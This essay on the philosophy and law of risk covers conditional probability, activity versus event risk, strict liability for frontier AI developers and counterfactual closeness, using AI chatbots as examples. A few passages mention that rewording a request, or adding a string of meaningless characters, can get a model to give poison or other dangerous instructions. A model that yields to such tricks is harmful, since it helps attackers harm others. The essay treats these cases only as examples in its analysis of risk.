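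Confusing the two figures could lead the directors into a bad mistake. The 2% figure is low only because they were unlikely to release the model. If they take it to be the risk of releasing the model and approve the release because they find that risk acceptable, they raise the chance of release to 100% and the chance of harm to 20%.

The overall probability of harm, which includes harm that doesn't depend on the release, is more useful to a health ministry with no say in the release. If the same harm has a 1% chance of happening when the company keeps the model private, perhaps through theft, the overall probability is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.029, or 2.9%. The ministry can use that number to plan hospital beds, but the directors cannot use it to decide whether to release the model.

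Sometimes it is certain that a company will not release a model, for example because it has destroyed every copy. The usual formula for the conditional probability of harm given release divides the probability that both occur by the probability of release. Both numbers are then zero, so the result is undefined. It still makes sense to say that releasing the model would have been risky, but judging this requires supposing that the release happened and asking what would probably have followed.

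In *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, Donato and Barton (2025) consider how databases should classify risks. They discuss a similar case, in which Paul walks under an unstable ceiling. They hold that his situation is risky even if the ceiling never falls, and whether or not he knows about the danger. But on the view they prefer, the ceiling poses a risk to Paul only while he is near it and wants not to be hurt, so the risk ends when he leaves. This is plausible for Paul's risk of injury, but walking under the ceiling is still risky when the room is empty, which is why someone should put a warning on the door.

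The Society's glossary defines *vulnerability* in the same conditional way, as the risk that exists given that some source of risk occurs, and it counts actions among the possible sources. A release can be very risky even if it is unlikely to happen, just as a town can be very vulnerable to floods even if floods are rare there.

### One activity, opposite effects

An activity can also lower the risk of one event and raise the risk of another. Suppose the company behind the chatbot makes it refuse all questions about children's medicines. The risk that the chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose falls to almost nothing. But some parents who would have asked it now guess the dose instead, so the risk that a parent guesses wrong goes up.

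Neither change alone shows whether the new policy is risky. If the policy prevents 100 wrong answers a year but leads to 150 wrong guesses, it is probably still worth having if the wrong answers are tenfold overdoses and most of the wrong guesses are doses slightly too small to bring down a fever. The company needs to know how many mistakes of each kind to expect and how severe they are, and to estimate what would happen if it left the chatbot alone.

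A safety team that tracks only wrong answers will report a success in either case. The report will be accurate about wrong answers, and the company will make a mistake only if it treats the report as an evaluation of the policy.

### Why severity counts in "this is risky"

Ebert and colleagues imagine an airline passenger with an irritating neighbour. The example suggests that severity matters more when people talk about activities than when they talk about events, probably because "there is a risk that" is followed by a description of the harm. Someone who hears "there is a risk that the plane will crash" already knows how bad that would be and mainly wants to know how likely it is. "This flight is risky" names no harm. A passenger who hears it has to decide whether to board, so it is useful as a warning only if it takes account of how bad the possible harms are.

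O'Sullivan and Mace support this explanation with their view that the concept of risk helps people choose between courses of action. They imagine someone choosing between two river crossings, one three times as far away as the other. The nearer one may be flooded, so she has to weigh how likely the flood is and how bad it would be to turn back against the longer walk. They also compare taking the bus to catch a flight, which may be too risky, with taking the bus home on a free evening, which is not risky. If the bus is equally likely to be late on both trips, the risk that it is late is the same, but only the trip to the airport is risky.

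That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because someone who prefers to talk about events can say that the relevant event is missing the flight, which cannot happen on the way home. A better comparison involves two flights that the traveller is equally likely to miss, one to a beach holiday and one to her mother's funeral. Taking the bus is riskier on the day of the funeral because missing the funeral would be worse. One could again name a different event, missing the funeral, but it is no more likely than missing the holiday.

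Severity also helps explain why Alex Honnold's climb without ropes seems so risky. Death is about as severe as an outcome can be for him, so even a modest probability of it is enough to make the climb seem risky. The Philosophers' Magazine also gives the example of a jazz musician, such as Miles Davis, improvising at the edge of his ability. Probability and severity explain this example less well, since a bad solo is neither likely nor terrible. Perhaps people call the improvisation risky because he could have played something safer.

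Activity risk should include severity because someone deciding what to do cannot ignore it. This is a better reason than ordinary usage, which is too loose to prove much. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) studied the everyday use of the noun "risk" and the adjective "risky" in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*. Ebert and colleagues cite this work as some evidence that probability multiplied by severity is a technical definition rather than the ordinary one. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* notes that people sometimes use "risk" to mean only the probability and sometimes only the severity.

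### Is activity risk the risk of one broad event?

There is a simple argument that activity risk is just event risk after all:

1. An activity is risky only because some harm may follow from it.
2. That some harm follows is itself an event.
3. So the risk of an activity is the risk of that one broad event.

If this is right, the two notions differ only in how much they cover. An assessor can then judge how risky a release is by estimating the probability that it causes some harm, without a separate theory of activities.

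**Conditionality.** The example of the company that will probably keep its model private shows that the conclusion needs amending. The event "the company releases the model and harm follows" has a probability of 2%, but the relevant figure is the 20% probability of harm given release. Logicians often read "if the company releases the model, harm follows" as "either the company does not release the model, or harm follows". This event does not give the relevant figure either. Its probability is 92% (90% + 2%), mostly because the company will probably not release the model. The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that, outside trivial cases, no reading of "if" produces statements whose probability always equals the conditional probability.

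A defender of the argument can reply that event risk always depends on a body of evidence, as Ebert and colleagues hold. The risk of the activity would then be the risk of harm given the present evidence and the assumption that the company releases the model. This is a good reply, and it gives the correct figure of 20%.

To assess the risk of releasing a model, a company's directors should assume that the model is released, but not that it has passed the checks that released models usually pass. Suppose the company normally releases a model only after it passes a strict audit. News of a release would then be good evidence that the model had passed, and so that harm was less likely. But releasing a model that failed its audit does not make it safer, so directors considering such a release have to assume that the model goes out as it is.

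**Severity.** The broad event also does not distinguish harms by severity. A chatbot with a million users will almost certainly annoy someone, so its probability of causing some harm is close to 1. By that measure, the chatbot is far riskier than a system that has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people but otherwise causes no harm.

Counting only serious harm does not solve the problem. If "serious" means at least one death, an activity with a 2% chance of killing one person counts as riskier than an activity with a 1% chance of killing 100,000. Raising the threshold to 1,000 deaths corrects this comparison, but an activity that would kill 999 people then counts as having no risk.

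What does work is to use many events instead of one: that at least one person dies, that at least two people die, and so on. Their probabilities contain everything needed to calculate expected deaths. Where N is the number of deaths:

expected deaths = Pr(N ≥ 1) + Pr(N ≥ 2) + Pr(N ≥ 3) + …

For the activity that may kill one person, only the first term is above zero, so the total is 0.02. For the activity that may kill 100,000 people, 100,000 terms equal 0.01, so the total is 1,000. Measuring severity in deaths therefore requires only the probabilities of events, but of more than one event. Comparing deaths with other harms, such as fraud or lost privacy, also requires a way to weigh them against each other, which probabilities cannot provide.

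"Some harm follows" is clearly a specified event in one sense, because the statement is true if any harm follows, including one that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a person can understand "something in this cellar will make me ill" without knowing what that thing is.

Unknown types of event are difficult to assign a probability to. Logan and colleagues count the consequences of both known and unknown types of event as part of an activity's risk, but their description of the risk contains only the types that the analyst has specified. Aven makes the same distinction in the podcast. He says that surprises cannot be quantified but are still an important aspect of risk, and gives the example of a medical treatment whose long-term effects nobody has data on. "Cannot" may be too strong, because an analyst could make a rough estimate from how often earlier treatments had unexpected effects. But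 that estimate would depend heavily on which treatments the analyst counted, and there may be few good comparisons for a new kind of AI model.

This makes the argument less useful but does not refute it, since something can be an event even if nobody knows its probability. An assessor who combines the probabilities of the harms she has listed will get the probability that at least one of them occurs, which she may easily mistake for the probability of any harm at all.

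**Risks that wrong people without harming them.** The remaining objection is to the claim that an activity is risky only because harm may follow. Suppose a man puts a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers to a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the stranger never finds out. Most people think the man has wronged the stranger. Some philosophers explain this by saying that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, for example because it goes against people's wish not to be exposed or takes away some of their safe options. Others think the act is wrong because killing the stranger would be wrong.

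If exposure to a risk is itself a harm and counts as part of the broad event, the reduction absurdly implies that all activities that expose someone to a risk are equally and maximally risky, because each is certain to cause some harm. The obvious remedy is to leave out the harm of exposure. There is good reason to do so, because someone is exposed to a risk only if something else bad might happen to him. Pulling the trigger is risky because the stranger might die, and any harm of exposure depends on that possibility.

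Whether an activity wrongs someone also seems to be separate from how risky it is. A patient may agree to an operation that has a one in six chance of killing her, because she will certainly die without it. The operation is as likely to kill her as pulling the trigger is to kill the stranger, but the surgeon does not wrong her, because she agreed and stands to benefit. Similarly, a company may impose the same risk of death on customers who have accepted it and on strangers who have never heard of the company, and only the strangers may have a complaint. So the premise still holds as a claim about what makes an activity risky, but it does not explain when imposing a risk is permissible.

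### What is left of the reduction

The risk of an activity seems to consist of the risks of many events, rather than the risk of one broad event. One can describe it by estimating, for each level of severity, the probability that harm at least that severe will follow if someone carries out the activity over a stated period. One activity is riskier than another if its probability is higher at every level. If it is more likely to cause small harms but less likely to cause disasters, deciding which is riskier also requires judging how much worse the disasters are.

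Under this weaker reduction, activity risk can in principle be fully described by events, their severity and the evidence about them. Aven might object that this replaces uncertainty with probability and so loses the difference between strong and weak evidence. An assessor can keep that difference by reporting the evidence alongside the probabilities, or by giving a range instead of a single number. The harder problem in practice is that nobody can list every possible event.

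Event risk cannot be reduced to activity risk. The Society's glossary comes close to attempting this, because it introduces every definition of risk by way of an activity. It covers earthquakes and storms by interpreting "activity" widely enough to include natural phenomena, and Logan and colleagues even list "life on earth" as an example. An activity that broad has every harm on the planet among its consequences, so calling it risky is uninformative. The reduction also fails for facts that are already settled. There may be a risk that the wall in Western Australia contains asbestos, but asbestos in the wall is not a consequence of drilling into it, and the risk that it is there is the same whether or not the owner drills.

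## Where one activity ends and another begins

"Life on earth" is too broad an activity to assess usefully, but an assessor still has to choose among narrower ones. For a company that sells access to an AI model, the activity could be one conversation, one customer's use of the model (a hospital's, say), the release of the model, everything the company does to build and sell models, or the work of the whole industry. The same facts can make one of these activities look safe and another look dangerous.

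Suppose that one conversation in 100 million leads to a serious harm, such as a poisoning, and that people have a billion conversations with the model each year. The expected number of harms is:

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10 a year

If the conversations go wrong independently of one another, the probability of at least one harm in the year is about 99.995%. For a hospital whose patients have a million conversations a year, it is about 1%. If 1,000 customers of that size account for all the conversations, each can truthfully report a 1% risk, although together they can expect ten harms a year.

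### What the probability is a probability of

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare this problem with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean it rained on about 40% of similar days in the past. It may also mean the chance of rain is 40% at any given moment, in which case they expect rain for about 40% of the day and think it almost certain to rain at some point. Or it may mean rain is certain, but only over 40% of the area. Similarly, the event "interaction i causes harm" usually has a low probability, but "some AI interaction causes harm during the year" has a much higher one, because the chances accumulate over users and time.

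Getting from the chance of rain at each moment to the chance for the whole day requires assuming that the weather changes during the day. If it will either rain all day or stay dry all day, the chance of rain is 40% both at each moment and for the day. The same can be true of AI harms. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw that would cause 100 harms in a billion conversations, and would cause none without the flaw. The expected number of harms is still ten, but the probability of at least one is only 10%. A developer who reported only that probability would make this model look much safer than the first, even though its worst year would be far worse.

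Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation suits them. The European Union's AI Act gives companies a motive, because a company whose system falls in a listed high-risk area can avoid the high-risk classification by judging that the system poses no significant risk. A company might even collect very little data, observe no harms and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

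A regulator who knows both the rate of harm per conversation and the number of conversations can work out the expected harms for a customer, a year or a whole industry. But if the regulator sets a limit on risk, someone still has to decide whether it applies to a conversation, a customer or a year.

### Which cases count as similar

The rate of one in 100 million is an average. If nine of the ten yearly harms come from 10 million conversations about doses of medicine, the rate is about one in 1.1 million in those conversations and one in 990 million in the rest. When a father asks the model about his daughter's fever medicine, his conversation belongs to the class of all conversations with the model, the class of those about doses and the class of those about a child's dose, and each class may have a different rate of harm. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such classes the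 *reference class problem*.

*Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm* (Burri, 2020) gives the example of an experienced dog owner who walks a gentle dog. The accident rate among such people in 2018 may differ from their rate over the ten years to 2018, and neither period is the single correct one to use. Burri concludes that there may often be no fact about how large a risk a particular person imposes.

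Even someone who knows which factors matter may be unable to measure them. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, treats this as a separate problem. She imagines the owner of a pit bull named Faustus, who calculates from national statistics that dog walking causes 0.00000137 accidents per hour. He knows that Faustus's breed is dangerous and their area is crowded, but also that he is an experienced owner, Faustus is good-natured and the leash is nearly always on. If he guesses the size of each effect, he might multiply by ten for the breed and by two for the crowds, then divide by five for his experience, by two for Faustus's temper and by two for the leash. These guesses cancel out, leaving him with the original figure. If the breed actually multiplies the risk by 1,000 rather than ten, his estimate is 100 times too low.

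Burri thinks a careful reasoner would usually refuse to put a number on a risk specific to one agent. She allows exceptions, such as the case of Lisa, an experienced owner who walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside. Every factor makes Lisa safer than average, so the average is an upper limit on her risk.

This argument works better against precise estimates than against rough ones. The owner of Faustus may not know whether his risk is one in a million or one in 50,000, but he can be confident that it is below one in ten, which is enough for some decisions. An AI company with records of a billion conversations can also measure many more factors than a dog owner can. When the company releases a new model, it is closer to the dog owner's position, because the old rates may no longer apply.

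Burri's earlier paper also suggests a limited use for broad classes of activity. People may stipulate what counts as an activity, following ordinary language, if they limit their claims to the average person who performs it. "Releasing powerful models is dangerous" could then be true even if one company's release is fairly safe.

### A leaking tank car

American courts have to choose which activity to consider when they decide whether someone is strictly liable for an accident. Usually a person who injures someone else has to pay only if they were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. But a person who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity", such as blasting with dynamite in a city, has to pay for the resulting harm however careful they were.

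The criteria come from the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of American law by the American Law Institute. The second Restatement tells courts to consider six factors:

- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm
- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- how inappropriate it is to the place
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

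The third Restatement keeps only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage".

In January 1979 a railway tank car leaked up to 4,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in an Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad yard near Chicago. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The railroad spent $981,022.75 on the clean-up and sued American Cyanamid, which had made the chemical and leased and loaded the car.

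In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), the railroad wanted to describe the activity as transporting acrylonitrile in a defective tank car, which would have made it easier to call dangerous. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected this description because the test under Illinois law is whether an activity is dangerous in its normal state. The court instead considered the shipping of acrylonitrile through the Chicago area, and still decided for the railroad, giving great weight to the homes near the yard. Cyanamid called this activity common because companies ship millions of gallons a year, but the court called it uncommon because very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile by tank car.

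An appeals court reversed the decision in 1990. Judge Richard Posner wrote in the opinion, which appears in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, that abnormal dangerousness is a property "not of substances, but of activities". He considered the relevant activity to be transporting acrylonitrile by rail through populated areas, whereas Cyanamid was a manufacturer that had shipped it. A manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity just because its product becomes dangerous when other people handle it, even if the manufacturer could foresee the danger.

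Posner thought that carelessness had caused the leak and that a carefully maintained tank car would hardly ever leak, so the railroad would have lost even if Cyanamid had counted as a transporter. But the choice of activity did affect which alternatives were relevant. A transporter can look for a safer route, although Posner doubted that trains could avoid cities at a reasonable cost. A manufacturer might be able to make a safer chemical, and Posner said that if this had been feasible, there would have been an argument for making manufacturers strictly liable.

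Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, agrees with the result but notes that the railroad took part in the same "activity" as Cyanamid, since it had agreed to let such chemicals pass through its yard. He would have paid more attention to whether the railroad had accepted the risk. The families living nearby had made no such agreement. An AI company's customers likewise take part in the activity by using its model, while the victims of an epidemic may never have heard of the model.

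### Taking care and doing less

Posner's interest in moving or reducing an activity draws on a distinction the legal economist Steven Shavell made in 1980 between preventing accidents by taking more care and preventing them by doing the dangerous thing less often. In Sykes's example of a chemical plant, a court may be fairly good at judging whether the owner maintains the plant properly but unable to judge whether the plant is too big.

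The company with ten expected harms a year could halve that number by installing a better filter, so that one conversation in 200 million causes harm. It could also keep its present filter and serve half as many conversations. Only the better filter lowers the risk per conversation, so a company that reports only that risk leaves out how many conversations it serves.

Negligence law leaves out much the same thing. If the company has installed every filter a court would expect, it pays for none of the ten harms, and the prospect of lawsuits gives it no reason to serve fewer people. Under strict liability it pays for all ten, so it has a reason to drop any use of the model that earns less than the harm it causes. But as Sykes emphasises, strict liability also gives potential victims who expect full compensation less reason to protect themselves. This objection is serious when users can easily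 check a chatbot's answers, but much less so for people who have no contact with the model.

Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should not consider whether an activity is common when deciding whether strict liability applies. If only one person in a town does something dangerous, a court can hold that person strictly liable. Once many neighbours do it too, it counts as common and they all escape strict liability, even though each of them is as dangerous as before and the town has more accidents. One company's activity can also count as common if it is pervasive, such as supplying natural gas through pipelines. Shavell finds no other country that restricts strict liability in this way.

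### Treating frontier AI like dynamite

Several proposals would apply this part of the law to the developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states that would make these developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms. It treats developing and releasing frontier models as the dangerous activity. The campaign group's summary of the proposal, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that a single failure, such as a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon, could cause more harm than any victim or insurer could absorb. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) also favours strict liability, on the grounds that AI developers admit they do not know what their technology can do.

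The legal scholar Gabriel Weil defends a similar view in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), where he describes training and deploying advanced AI as a risky activity that can harm people who are not party to any transaction with the developer. Elsewhere Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not common, because it takes enormous computing resources. The main question under the third Restatement is then whether a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care.

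The first of these points depends on how the activity is described. Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them. A court that described the activity as supplying chatbots to the public might compare it to supplying gas and call it common. Shavell would say this should make no difference, and he seems to be right, since a model does not become less dangerous when more people use it.

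*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes such liability and predicts that any liability regime for frontier AI would in practice become strict liability. The paper describes AI as a platform technology that will eventually support almost all economic and social activity, and points out that American law largely protects the providers of such technologies from liability for misuse. The comparison with platform technologies such as electricity or the telephone is fair when someone uses a model to write a fraudulent email. It is less persuasive when a model gives someone expert help with a pathogen, because electricity adds little to what a would-be poisoner can do.

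Posner's distinction between manufacturing and transporting may be a harder obstacle. A developer could say that it only makes the model and that other people use it dangerously. However, Posner distinguished earlier cases partly by how much control the defendant had, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request or close an account. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download gives up this control and so looks more like a mere manufacturer. It would be odd if that reduced its exposure to strict liability, since giving up control may well make the release more dangerous.

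Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, divides the development of a model into training, capability enhancement, release and internal deployment. These stages can lead to different harms; for example, a thief can steal an unreleased model. A victim may be unable to tell which stage caused the harm, so she may prefer a law that covers all of them together. But a board deciding whether to release a trained model needs to assess the release separately.

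Another option is to judge the product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a plaintiff who claims that a design is defective would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. The bill also provides for strict liability. A design test can identify a missing filter, but a model with the best feasible design may still cause ten harms a year because people use it a billion times.

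### Choosing the activity

Event risk has a similar problem. "The model helps cause an epidemic" does not specify how many people fall ill, how much the model helps or whether later versions count. An assessor can make almost any harm improbable by adding details. An epidemic that begins in Lyon in March, for example, is much less probable than an epidemic anywhere at any time. Gasiola and colleagues compare two readings, that a given interaction causes harm and that some interaction in a year does, and both describe events. Strict liability requires describing both the activity and the event, because it covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. The district court noted that if the tank car had rolled away and hit a worker, Cyanamid would not have been strictly liable just because the car contained acrylonitrile.

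The choice of an activity is not arbitrary if it matches a decision that someone faces. A hospital should assess its own use of a model, because that is what it can start or stop. The developer should assess the whole release, for all the users it expects and the period its decision covers. It cannot rely on the hospital's 1% figure, because it is deciding about all 1,000 customers. A legislature considering a law for every developer should assess the whole industry. All three can be right about the risk of what they are assessing.

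A company should not be able to avoid a risk limit by splitting one activity into several. If a regulator allows one expected harm per release, a company whose model is expected to cause ten harms could release it as 20 nearly identical versions, each with half an expected harm. The regulator should count these versions as one release.

Combining activities can also hide risk. Conversations about doses make up 1% of the billion conversations but cause nine of the ten harms. The company can block or restrict them, so it should assess them separately even if the release as a whole looks acceptable. It has no reason to separate Tuesday's conversations from Wednesday's unless their rates of harm differ and it could act on the difference.

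The description should also include what the decision-maker knows about the case, such as a failed audit. The district court had a good reason to ignore the defective tank car, because it was deciding how to classify a type of shipment and the railroad could still sue for negligence.

Assessors should choose the activity and the period before they see the results, and should use the same ones for competing companies. A developer that reports harms per year while it has few users, then switches to harms per conversation once it has many, can show a falling risk while the number of victims rises.

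## Counterfactual reasoning: what could easily happen and what would happen otherwise

Suppose one person warns that a new AI model could easily help a poisoner, and another replies that the poisoner would have managed without it. Both are reasoning about circumstances that differ from the actual ones, but they do not contradict each other, because the first is talking about how little would have to change for harm to follow and the second about what difference the model makes.

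If rewording a request is enough to get the model to explain how to make a poison, harm could easily happen. But releasing the model may add almost no risk if any library has a book with the same explanation. Pritchard's coincidence bomb, by contrast, explodes only if horses, footballers and the Queen all behave very strangely, so harm could not easily happen. Yet the scientist who plants the bomb adds all the risk, because without it nothing would explode.

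### How close harm is if the activity goes ahead

The modal account ranks events by how little the world would have to change for them to occur. If it were applied to activities without adjustment, an activity would look safe just because nobody is likely to carry it out. The natural adjustment is to consider only the worlds where someone does carry it out, and to ask how close the nearest harm is.

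The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory has a formula that fits this idea. It gives every possible world a whole number, starting at 0, and gives a proposition the lowest number of any world in which it is true. Spohn uses the numbers for degrees of disbelief. As *What I Disbelieve* (2026) explains, someone who gives a proposition rank 3 disbelieves it more firmly than a proposition at rank 2. The same mathematics can be used for closeness, with a higher rank meaning that a world is more remote. Writing κ for rank, A for the activity and H for harm:

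κ(H | A) = κ(H and A) − κ(A)

Suppose a company is determined to keep a model private. Releasing it has rank 3, and releasing it with serious harm as a result has rank 4. Harm through release is a remote event, but releasing the model is a risky activity because harm is only one step beyond release (4 − 3 = 1). In the terms of *RankPL* (2017), the formula shifts the release down to rank 0 and keeps the distances between the worlds in which it happens. If the result were 0, harm would occur in at least one of the closest worlds where the company releases the model. On the standard analysis of counterfactuals, this means that harm *might* follow a release, and that it *would* follow if it occurred in all of those worlds.

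Because ranks use subtraction where conditional probability uses division, the formula still works when a release has zero probability, provided its rank is finite. Probability theory can be extended in a similar way, so this is not a decisive advantage for closeness. *Default Logic in a Coherent Setting* describes a series of probability functions in which later functions cover events to which earlier ones assign zero probability. Each event belongs to a numbered layer determined by which function gives it a positive probability, and these layers have the same formal properties as Spohn's ranks.

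If the company releases the model, the release has rank 0 because it is part of the actual world. The formula then subtracts 0, so the activity and the event "the company releases the model and harm follows" get the same rank. People who assess a product already on sale therefore have little reason to notice the difference between the two measures.

It is less certain that this shared rank will be 1. If every distance carries over, harm through release drops from rank 4 to rank 1 once the company goes ahead. But a release changes which world is actual, and distances from the new actual world may be different. If the closest release used to be one with an audited model, for example, and the directors skip the audit, harm may be closer than the earlier calculation implied. (If harm does follow, its rank is 0 whatever anyone knew, so the asbestos objection applies to activities too.)

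In the bad jumper example, Grossi avoids this mistake by imagining the jump with the same terrain, wind, width of water and jumper's abilities. For the directors, that means keeping the model's actual safeguards fixed.

The subtraction also requires knowing how large the gaps between ranks are, not just the order of the worlds. Suppose the company already runs a telephone advice line, which has rank 0, and serious harm through the line has rank 2. The difference is 2, so releasing the model, with a difference of 1, is the riskier activity. If the ranks 0, 2, 3 and 4 are replaced with 0, 4, 9 and 16, the order stays the same, but the differences become 4 for the advice line and 7 for the release, so the advice line is riskier. It is far from clear what would determine the size of these gaps for possible worlds. The order is enough to compare two harms from the same activity, because the formula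 subtracts the same number from both.

Grossi notes that, on the similarity analysis, a counterfactual can be true even if the chance of its second part given its first is arbitrarily close to zero. Some philosophers reject this analysis and tie counterfactuals to that chance instead. On their view, asking what would happen if the company released the model is again asking about the conditional probability of harm.

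### Small changes to an AI system

Closeness is easier to assess for a particular system. A tester can look for the smallest change in the user, the input or the settings that would turn an acceptable result into a harmful one. For example, a chatbot might give a parent the right medicine dose for a "toddler" but the wrong one for a "2 yr old".

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) shows how changing the environment can distinguish two systems with nearly the same record. The researchers trained two simple agents to collect a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only on mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like those A had trained on, each agent went left 99.6% of the time when the pill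 was there. The researchers then placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor. B still reached a left-hand pill 99.6% of the time, but A did so only 53.6% of the time, because it was using the floor to choose which way to go.

A was therefore one small change away from failure, but B was not. Expressing this difference as a probability would require knowing how often the floor and the pill will fail to match in practice. The figures imply that A fails in roughly nine out of ten mismatched mazes, so if one maze in ten is mismatched, it will fail about 10% of the time overall. The experiment revealed A's weakness without that forecast, which is a good reason to test how close a system is to failure, even if probability should guide the final decision.

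*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) draws a related contrast between measures of error for systems whose predictions should not depend on certain demographic details. One measure averages the error over many altered versions of each input. Another averages over only the worst fraction of the alterations or, in the extreme case, takes the single worst. Suppose a tester rewords a medical question in 1,000 ways and gets 999 correct doses and one tenfold dose. The average error is small, but the worst case is as bad as for a chatbot that always gives the tenfold dose. The worst-case measure does not quite capture closeness, because the tester chooses a range of changes and looks for the worst result, rather than choosing a harm and looking for the smallest change that produces it.

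She also has to decide which changes count. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, reports a test by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, which counts something as close at a given time if a slight variation in the initial conditions would have led to it. Dutant points out that the test doesn't specify how slight the variation must be or how far back the initial conditions lie. The tester could go back one second and consider a different random draw by the chatbot, or go back a year and consider different training data.

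Dutant, writing about when a belief is safe from error, distinguishes two kinds of closeness. *Counterfactual closeness* depends on what could have happened in the specific circumstances, while *normalized closeness* depends on what happens in similar situations that are at least as normal as the actual one. In one of his examples, a hidden protector steps in whenever a person is about to form a false belief. With the protector there, the person could not easily go wrong, but he could in a more normal situation without one.

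A supervised trial of a chatbot has the same structure. Suppose employees read every reply and stop any dangerous one before it reaches a customer. Harm is not counterfactually close during the trial, because an employee would intervene, but it may still be very close in the normalized sense. A company planning a general release should care more about the normalized sense, because employees will not be checking a billion replies after release.

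Assa (2026), in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, argues that an institution's endorsement of a true claim can be fragile, in that small changes to the data or the model would have produced false reassurance. For example, testers may find a dangerous flaw only because one of them misspelled a word. Their report is correct, but the company should not put much trust in its testing, which could easily have missed the flaw. Assa would let an institution act on a "working commitment", for instance by restricting a system, before it knows enough to certify anything.

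### Near misses and worse versions of the past

A near miss is an incident in which harm almost occurred. For example, suppose a chatbot tells a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine, and she notices the error because the bottle does not hold that much. If the bottle had been fuller or the parent more tired, the child could have been poisoned.

Near misses are also useful evidence about probability, since they are usually more common than the harms. Suppose parents report 297 wrong doses in a year. If they notice and report 99% of all wrong doses, there were probably about 300, of which about three went unnoticed or unreported. The 99% is the least reliable number in this estimate, because parents who don't notice a wrong dose can't report it. The company should also record what prevented the harm in each incident. If each parent just happened to look at the bottle,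 the company has been relying on luck. If a separate program blocked all the wrong doses, the chatbot is still making errors, but that program would also have to fail before a child is poisoned.

Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, propose a systematic search for *downward counterfactuals*, the ways in which a past event could plausibly have turned out worse. They credit the general approach to Woo, who proposed it for hazards such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Their version starts with a collection of real AI incidents and has four steps:

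1. Sort the incidents by whether someone made the system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, and by whether this happened before or after deployment.
2. Group similar incidents within each category.
3. Try to think of a plausible version of each incident that is severe enough, and discard the incident if none comes to mind within a time limit.
4. Link the remaining incidents back to their groups, and study worse versions of those groups.

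In their illustration, severity runs from 1 (almost no harm) to 5 (a threat to human existence), and they keep an incident only if a worse version of it reaches at least 4 (lethal harm). For example, they keep a group of incidents in which people used AI to make fake sexual videos of real women, because such a video could drive a victim to suicide.

The outcome depends heavily on what the researchers can imagine. Aliman and colleagues discarded a group that includes inaccurate AI-aided diagnoses, although a fatal misdiagnosis is easy to think of. They kept another group that includes medical biases appearing only after deployment. They acknowledge that the exercise cannot predict the future and that finding no danger does not show there is none. The procedure also selects for severity and requires only that the worse version be plausible, so an assessor can use it to identify incidents that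 might have been lethal, but not to determine which of them nearly were.

An assessor who wants a particular verdict can often get it by choosing how to measure closeness. For example, a model might give out dangerous instructions when a request ends with a certain string of 20 meaningless characters. A critic could call the harm close because it takes only 20 extra keystrokes, while the developer could call it remote because nobody would type that string by accident. Each is right about some users, since a parent will never type the string but an attacker whose software tries millions of strings may find it within hours.

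Counting the words that differ between two requests does not solve this problem. *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs of requests that share as much context as possible but differ in whether they ask for a harmful capability. A harmless request and a harmful one can therefore differ by only a few words, even though the people who would send them may have little in common.

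Hirvelä offers some protection against choosing a measure because it gives a convenient answer. He holds that comparisons should keep the same initial conditions fixed for every event, and that these conditions must not themselves determine whether the event happens. For example, a developer who assumes that every customer obeys the terms of use has ruled out misuse before the assessment begins. It would also help to report what would have to change for the harm to occur, who could change it, and whether they would be trying to. Readers who disagree about how close the harm is could then see why they disagree.

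### The difference an activity makes

The *marginal risk* of an activity is the risk with the activity minus the risk at the *baseline*, the situation without it. In the earlier example, serious harm has a 20% chance if the company releases its model and a 1% chance if it does not, so the release has a marginal risk of 19 percentage points. Marginal risk can also be negative. A chatbot that sometimes gives wrong doses still reduces risk if parents would otherwise make worse guesses.

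Marginal risk is attractive because it measures what a decision changes. An expensive safeguard that makes the world no safer may be a poor use of money. The idea is also familiar from other industries. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

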